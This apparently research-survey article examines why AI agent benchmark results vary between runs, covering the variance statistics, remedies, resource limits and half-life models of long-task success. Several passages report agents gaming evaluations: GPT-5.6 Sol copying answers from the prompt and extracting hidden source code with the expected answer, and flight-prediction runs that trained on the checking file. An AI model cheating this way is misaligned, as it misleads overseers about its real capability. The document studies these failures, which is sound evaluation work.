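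Knowing which tasks are borderline helps developers decide where to look for fragile behaviour and which tasks to run more times. But five runs identify these tasks only roughly. A task with a 90% success rate passes all five runs 59% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 might fail some of the 12 tasks it always passed if they were run more times.

The audit's second test of the same agent shows how uncertain such counts are. Sediqin and colleagues picked 50 of the 87 tasks and ran them five more times with the same settings. The results of 23 tasks changed between pass, partial and fail, although the first test suggested about 13 would. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Something outside the recorded settings, such as the model provider's servers, may have changed between the tests.

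Newer models also have unstable results. The audit used public runs of five recent models on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line. It treated the first of a model's five runs on each task as the official result. Of the 180 official passes, 68 were on tasks that the same model failed in at least one of its other four runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 official passes.

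An official pass is also likely to be better than the agent's average on that task. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of two tasks and happens to pass only one, repeat runs can only lower its average on that task and raise its average on the other. The audit found both effects, and they nearly cancelled out over all tasks on Agents' Last Exam.

### When variation is harmless

Two runs can take different routes to the same correct result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent adding input checks to a login form. It may change the web page first and the server second, or write tests before doing either. Varying the order between runs lowers the agent's trajectory consistency, but doesn't affect the user if the finished code is the same. An agent with several routes may also do better when one of them is blocked. The researchers suggest leaving trajectory consistency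 out of the score when varied output is the purpose, as with a brainstorming tool.

Differences in the steps an agent takes from run to run matter more when the steps themselves have consequences. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent can look up a customer's flights and membership in either order without affecting its score. But an agent that books the wrong flight, cancels it and books the right one may have charged the customer a fee, even though the final booking is correct. An agent's work is also harder to audit or undo when the order of its steps changes between runs.

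An agent can reach a correct final result by an unacceptable method. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study in which 27% to 78% of reported successes had broken procedural rules. In their own audit, they found no legitimate source for the answer in 10 of 21 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of these runs, the agent had copied from the prompt a value it was supposed to calculate. A run that copies the answer and a run that calculates it both count as passes, so pass^k scores them as consistent.

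How much variation is acceptable also depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can reject a bad one and ask again, so pass@k is a reasonable guide to how useful the assistant is. A customer-service agent that issues refunds without review may give different answers to two customers with the same claim. For that agent, pass^k on the final decision matters far more than whether it looks up the order before the refund policy.

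## Where agent runs part and what makes them differ

Two runs of an agent on the same task usually start to differ within the first few dozen tokens the model writes. A difference in wording may have no effect on the result, but it can lead the agent to open a different file or call a different tool. From then on, the agent has different information in each run.

### One task, two outcomes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero. The agent had to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a long list. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning in both runs, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

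In the first run, the model assumed a file's location and searched only that file, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The assumption was correct, but in the first run the model put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, the model looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

When a model just writes text, a changed word affects only the model's later words. The texts about Feynman that diverged at "Queens" and "New York City" still drew on the same prompt and trained weights. An agent's command brings in new text from outside the model, so after the first search the two Django runs had seen different parts of the code. An agent also changes its environment, and a badly edited file stays that way until the agent repairs it. But the environment can make two runs converge again, such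 as when both run the same test and read the same error message.

A single pair of runs can't show that the wording caused the failure, because the run with the narrow search might have put the code in the right place on another try. Restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the success rates would show whether the wording affects success.

### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

The Django runs belong to a collection of 60,000 trajectories. Bjarnason and colleagues built six agents by combining three open models with two scaffolds. They ran each agent at temperature zero and at the temperature its developers recommend. In each of these twelve settings, the agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified ten times. In each task, the agent must fix a reported problem in real software, and automatic tests check the result. The table shows three of the six agents.

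| Agent (model and scaffold) | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4–26.4% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8–25.2% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8–32.4% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2–21.4% | 1.0 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8–65.0% | 1.1 points |
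| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 60.6–66.6% | 1.6 points |

Across the twelve settings, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten runs are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. More runs would widen this gap, so the standard deviation is more useful for comparing agents. Its median across the settings was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two equally good agents that each run the benchmark once would therefore differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

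Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier for any of the six agents. Some standard deviations were higher, but an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so the increases are weak evidence of a real change. Scores can clearly vary this much without random sampling. At temperature zero, rounding differences that depend on the server's load can still change which token the model picks, and tools can also respond differently. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was 11 points lower at temperature zero than at its recommended temperature. Devstral-2's score did not change significantly.

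The researchers located where two runs part by finding the first token that differed between their trajectories. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature zero. In all these cases, the runs typically parted within the first 1% of the trajectory.

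Sampling should produce such early differences. If two runs have a 13% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, half of all pairs will have diverged by the fifth token. Yet most pairs still end with the same result. By the formula for within-task variance, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means that two runs of the same task have different results about 22% of the time. The first different token therefore marks where the wording diverges, but the plans may not diverge until much later. The first different command would be a better marker, though using it would require deciding which commands count as equivalent.

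Repeated attempts helped some agents a lot. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2 gained the most from retrying, 24.9 points, when it used R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Its resulting score of 60.3% was still lower than the 63.8% it averaged in a single attempt with a different scaffold, nano-agent.

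Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and 36 runs for a gain of 1 point. The 90% chance used in earlier examples requires 12 and 48 runs, respectively. The steadiest agent had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so 8 runs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain.

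The exact figures may not apply to newer agents. All three models are open models that score far lower than today's leading systems, and both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the model's input. Many commercial agents summarise older parts of the conversation to save space, and two runs can also differ in what those summaries contain.

### What each remedy achieved

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove the causes of variation one at a time. Their agents operated a desktop computer in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office programs, browsers and system settings. The researchers ran every task three times under each condition and compared the share of tasks that the agents completed successfully all three times (pass^3).

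They first removed the model's own randomness by running three smaller models at temperature zero, with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Mixed results make sense because removing randomness makes mistakes repeatable too. A task that an agent used to solve nine times out of ten may become one that it always solves or always fails.

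None of the three models became fully consistent. OpenCUA solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run but only 18.0% in all three runs. If the model's calculations were repeatable, the remaining variation must have come from the desktop. For instance, a window that opens slightly later in one run may be missing from that run's screenshot, so the model receives a different input.

The researchers next had each model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and reused that plan in every run, still at temperature zero. Qwen3-VL-8B returned to 21.9%, about where it had started. OpenCUA kept its gain, at 18.8%, while UI-TARS-1.5 lost most of its gain and ended at 16.9%. Reusing a plan helps only if the plan is good, and nobody had checked whether these plans worked.

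For the other remedies, the researchers used three stronger models. The table gives pass^3 in each setting.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, with no explanation of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
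| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The cosmetic changes did not affect what the agent had to do, yet Claude's pass^3 fell by a statistically significant 5.5 points. GPT-5's smaller drop could be due to chance.

The researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grading program checked, without giving away the solution, and this helped all three models. For example, if a task says only to export a chart but the grading program accepts just one file format, an agent that sometimes picks another reasonable format will fail some of its runs.

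Much of this gain came from solving more tasks rather than from behaving more consistently on the same ones. GPT-5's average single-run success rate rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so the gap between them narrowed by less than 2 points. The gain also came partly from fixing the benchmark, because the graders had checked for requirements that the instructions left out. But ordinary users leave out requirements too, so the finding probably matters outside the benchmark.

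Explaining what went wrong after a failed attempt worked better still, especially for Kimi. The explanations came from another language model, which played the user and compared the agent's actions with the grading results. In practice, a real user would have to notice and explain the failure. This method is also more expensive because each run could include several attempts.

Plans based on earlier runs gave mixed results. After several runs of a task, a language model summarised what had worked and failed, and the agent received the summary as a plan for its next runs. With one revision, this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude did slightly worse than without a plan. The researchers suspect that its summaries were incomplete because Claude often works by writing code, whose effects don't show up on the screen. They used the correct grades to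 label the earlier runs and tested the plans on the same tasks, so the gains don't show that an agent would become more reliable on new tasks.

Clarifying the task has the best support of these remedies. It improved every model tested and needs no extra attempts. Deterministic decoding makes debugging easier, but a developer would have to test whether it makes a particular agent more or less reliable.

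### The same job 52 times

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how much better one successful run is than another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this on a single task, in which agents had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score, calculated on a million flights the agents never saw, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and the original program scored 0.7148.

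Three agents worked with each of two models, and each of the six pairings did the task 52 times with the same data, prompt and computing budget. In the median pairing, the standard deviation of the score across runs was 0.0107. The average scores of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart, so repeating a run typically changed the score by more than switching to another pairing would. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

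Among runs that followed the rules, scores were spread almost evenly around the median of 0.7412, with the 5th percentile 0.0192 below it and the 95th percentile 0.0175 above. All these runs improved on the original program, the weakest by only 0.0007.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules. Five trained the program on a labelled file meant only for checking results, and the other five calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights they were predicting. The seven highest scores, up to 0.8293, all came from these ten runs. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring run without checking how the agent reached its score is therefore quite likely to pick one that broke the rules.

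Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated what a team would gain by making several attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the labelled checking file. The table shows how the chosen program would score on the unseen flights.

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
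| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

The gains shrink as attempts are added. If a single attempt falls below some score with probability F, all k attempts fall below it with probability Fᵏ, so the median of the best attempt is the score where Fᵏ = 0.5. For three attempts, F is 0.79, so the best of three is typically as good as the 79th percentile of single attempts. Seven more attempts raise this only to the 93rd percentile. Extra attempts mainly protect against a bad result, so the 5th percentile of the best score rises much more than the 95th.

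Choosing the best of three works well here because the programs ranked almost exactly the same on the checking file as on the unseen flights. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original, and the gain from choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Much of what the agents had found, and much of what the selection rewarded, was specific to one year's flights.

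A few runs are enough to find a better program but too few to tell which agent is better. When two agents using the same model were compared by their average over three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. In a further test, a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, but the smaller model still came out ahead 28% of the time when each was run once. Detecting this difference between models would take about 21 runs of each, and telling the best and worst agents apart on the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers come from one task and could be quite different for a task with more or less room for different approaches.

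### Memory and time limits

Every run in the flight study had the same computing budget, and runs that used more of it tended to score higher. Published agent scores often come from machines with different limits, which can change the results even if the model and the scaffold are the same.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. In the strictest, the system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment. Faults in the test set-up ended 5.8% of attempts under that setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

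Tripling the resources allowed at the strictest setting hardly changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the success rate by almost 4 points, although crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so at least 2 points of the rise must have come from approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

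In one Terminal-Bench task, which involves fitting a statistical model, a resource limit can determine the result. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any code for the task. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. An agent that switches between these approaches from run to run may succeed with either on a large machine, but on a small one its choice of approach determines whether it passes.

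The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. This test covered 227 problems with ten attempts each. If the within-task variance was about 0.11, as in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of this difference is about 1 point. Scores rose steadily with memory, but the true effect on this benchmark could be close to zero.

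Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a revised Terminal-Bench had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with the scaffold Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, though the two ran different sets of models. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the scaffold Codex than with Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared when attempts could run up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Some users will value that, but the score alone doesn't show whether a scaffold is faster or better at solving problems.

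A slow server can also cause an agent to fail a task that has a time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but did not measure the effect. An agent that usually finishes just within the limit could take the same steps at night and in the afternoon, but pass only at night.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon's cloud division removed both the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2. They ran the benchmark five times with each model, and pass rates rose by roughly 5–10% across models. This supports Anthropic's result with models from several companies, but because the researchers removed both limits together, we can't tell which mattered more.

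Averaging over several runs does not remove effects that are common to every run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes testing two coding models four times on each benchmark because of infrastructure noise. Every Terminal-Bench task had 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory. If this generous hardware raises scores, it raises them in all four runs. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless both agents ran under documented, matching conditions.

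The tasks can also change. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and 12 of these had broken because an outside package, service or website had changed since the benchmark came out. An agent could pass such a task one month and fail it a few months later without any change to its model or scaffold. Where possible, the researchers removed the outside dependency or pinned its version.

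## How differences add up over long agent tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. In the simplest model, such a mistake is equally likely in every minute of work, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life.

### The half-life model

If h is the half-life and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

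S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to explain results from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. The model would hold exactly if a task were a chain of small steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and one failed step made the whole task fail. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would then complete 0.7², or 49%, of two-hour tasks.

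Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. A user who wants an 80% success rate instead of 50% would therefore have to give the agent tasks about a third as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both lengths for recent models, as 50% and 80% time horizons, so their ratio is a test of the prediction. The table takes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Ord's paper and those for GPT-5 from a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

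| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 0.19 or less |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), likewise reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. But the other ratios exceed the prediction by more, which is harder to explain by noise.

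The Mythos figures are the least certain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this task set. Shorter estimates can also be very uncertain. For example, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

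The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. In one such run, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer (METR, 2026).

METR published a newer update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news report by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update includes longer tasks. Citing The Information, the report puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. This figure is second-hand, and one horizon isn't enough to test the half-life model, which needs two points on the curve.

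### Success rates that fall more slowly

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by another analyst's fit of a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute if it has not failed yet. It stays constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. For AI models κ was about 0.6, and for people about 0.37.

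METR uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The table shows the longest task an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do at higher success rates under each curve.

| Success rate | Half-life model | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |

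The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is a twentieth of the one from the log-logistic fit. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A success curve can flatten out even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It completes 48% of two-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that result would give 23% at four hours and 5% at eight, but the mixture gives 28% and 13%. The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to decline overall because the longer tasks the agent completes are mostly the easier kind.

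Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less is always compatible with constant hazards that differ between tasks. The same curve is also compatible with hazards that rise during each task, so measuring it better could not settle the question.

Repeated runs of a task can help estimate the chance of success on longer tasks. Suppose an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty, s sets the time scale, and k describes how the hazard (the rate of failure at each moment) changes during the task. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and the chance of passing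 a one-hour task twice equals the chance of passing a two-hour task with the same Z once.

In METR's newer data, the typical estimate of 1/k for the most capable models was about 0.52, so passing a one-hour task twice was only as hard for them as passing a 1.4-hour task once. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which requiring success on all four of four attempts shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If the hazard were constant within each task, this requirement would cut the horizon to a quarter.

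These results suggest that the hazard rises within tasks, whereas Ord concluded the opposite from the single-run curve. However, they depend on several assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. For example, if runs launched together share a fault, they succeed or fail together more often, which also makes the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches. The confidence interval for 1/k was entirely below 1 for all five leading models in the older data and for three of five in the newer data. But in another test of the newer data, limited to tasks on which METR had timed people, the interval was not entirely below 1 for any of the ten leading models.

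Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 could mean that errors compound as the agent works, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

### From five minutes to two hours

The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how much work an agent has to do. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found in *Beyond pass@1* that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The table gives average success rates with the simpler scaffold.

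| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

The longest tasks take a person at least 24 times as long as the shortest. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks. If its risk of failure were constant for each minute a person would need, it would complete at most 0.929²⁴, or 17%, of the longest tasks, but it completed 80%. The decline also depended on the kind of work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

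Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but this doesn't hold for all models. They assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones, which is a rough guess. If errors were independent, Qwen3 30B would then succeed on 33% of these longer tasks, but it succeeded on only 22%. DeepSeek V3 did better than the same calculation predicts, with 85% rather than 74%.

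One paper ranks models by their success on the shortest tasks, which it calls capability, and by their success on the longest ones, which it calls reliability. The two rankings differ. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on short tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. This is good evidence that short tests can be misleading. But both measures are average pass rates, so the comparison doesn't show how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats the same task.

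The study's "variance amplification factor" doesn't show this either. It is the variance of success rates among the longer tasks divided by the variance among the shorter ones, and it was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones. That fall alone multiplies the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by 2.4, from 0.057 to 0.140. The reported factor was 2.6, so it mostly reflects the lower success rate.

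Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the best models had "meltdowns" in 13% and 19% of their longest tasks. Their detector measures how varied the last five tool calls were, with a threshold of 1.711 bits. An agent stuck repeating one call scores zero. Five calls exceed the threshold only if they include at least four different tools, so the better models may just have used more of their tools.

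### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Experimenters can avoid much of the problem of unequal difficulty by lengthening one kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares how well three curves fit data from 10,664 agent trajectories. Geometric decay, which is the half-life model counted in steps, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. None of the three curves had a declining hazard, so the comparison could not show whether such a curve would fit better.

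*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments on whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The models had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running sum, which requires no planning. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and mistakes in a model's earlier output led to further mistakes. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this happened regardless of model size but stopped when the models reasoned before answering.

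Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step until its first error, and a 5% chance afterwards. Averaged over many runs, the error rate rises from 1% at the first step to 3.5% at the hundredth, and the agent makes about 2.5 errors in 100 steps, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%. If a single error ruins the task, the extra errors don't change the pass rate. They matter when the agent could have repaired the first error, or when partly correct work has some value.

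The model stayed accurate for longer when its input included only the most recent turns. A running sum needs no older information, but an agent that forgets its instructions or an earlier discovery may do worse. Asking the model to check its own work used more tokens and did not fully solve the problem. When Khanal and colleagues gave agents a scratchpad for notes, scores on long tasks fell for six models and hardly changed for the other four.

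Agents can last longer on a task if they repair their own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake that would be fatal if uncorrected in 2% of steps, and never repairs one, has a half-life of 34 steps, meaning that about half of its runs get that far. If it repairs three quarters of these mistakes, the rate of fatal mistakes falls to 0.5% and the half-life rises to 138 steps. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 agent and 32 of a later model, and found that the later one was much better at adapting instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. Such feedback is often missing in conversations, where Philippe Laban and colleagues found in a 2025 study that models did not recover after taking a wrong turn.

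### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that reason for longer fail in a less consistent way. They split a model's expected error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between runs.

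A higher incoherence score does not mean that an agent fails more often. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent that passes a task with probability p has an expected squared error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. An agent that passes every task 10% of the time scores 0.1, and one that passes every task 90% of the time scores 0.9.

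The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on science, coding and safety tests. Incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the runs of each science question and coding task at the median length. Errors in the longer runs were more incoherent, but accuracy was about the same.

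This means differences in difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer in runs where its answer is already uncertain. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about equally incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced only the variance, as averaging repeated forecasts of an event does. But an agent can't average actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

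Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this prediction only weakly. The tests had clear correct answers, and the researchers worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen objective. The measure also compares results rather than goals, so an agent that pursued one harmful goal in several different ways could count as incoherent.

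### What a predictability limit could mean for an agent

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, not a limit on how far ahead its results can be predicted. Under the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of ten hours completes 93% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 6% of forty-hour tasks. Its results are hardest to predict on ten-hour tasks. On forty-hour tasks they are about as predictable as on one-hour tasks, because the agent nearly always fails. Horizons also grow as models improve, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in Lee's summary. Lorenz's limit on weather prediction, by contrast, would remain even with better data.

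An agent's steps and its final result need separate forecasts, because the result may stay predictable even though the exact wording usually becomes unpredictable within the first 1% of a trajectory. In the flight-delay experiment, the agents wrote different programs from run to run, but every run that followed the rules improved on the original program.

It might be useful to identify when a run's result becomes predictable. Researchers could save the agent and its environment at several points, restart many times from each, and record how often the agent succeeds. If the success rate is already near 0% or 100% early in the run, the later steps hardly affect the result. If it stays near 50% until late, even someone who had watched every step could not have predicted the result much earlier.

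Such an experiment could find where in a run the result is decided. To establish a counterpart to the two-week limit on weather forecasts, researchers would also have to show that making two starting states more and more alike eventually stops extending how long the runs stay similar. There is no evidence of this for agents, and under greedy decoding a small enough difference usually leaves the text unchanged.
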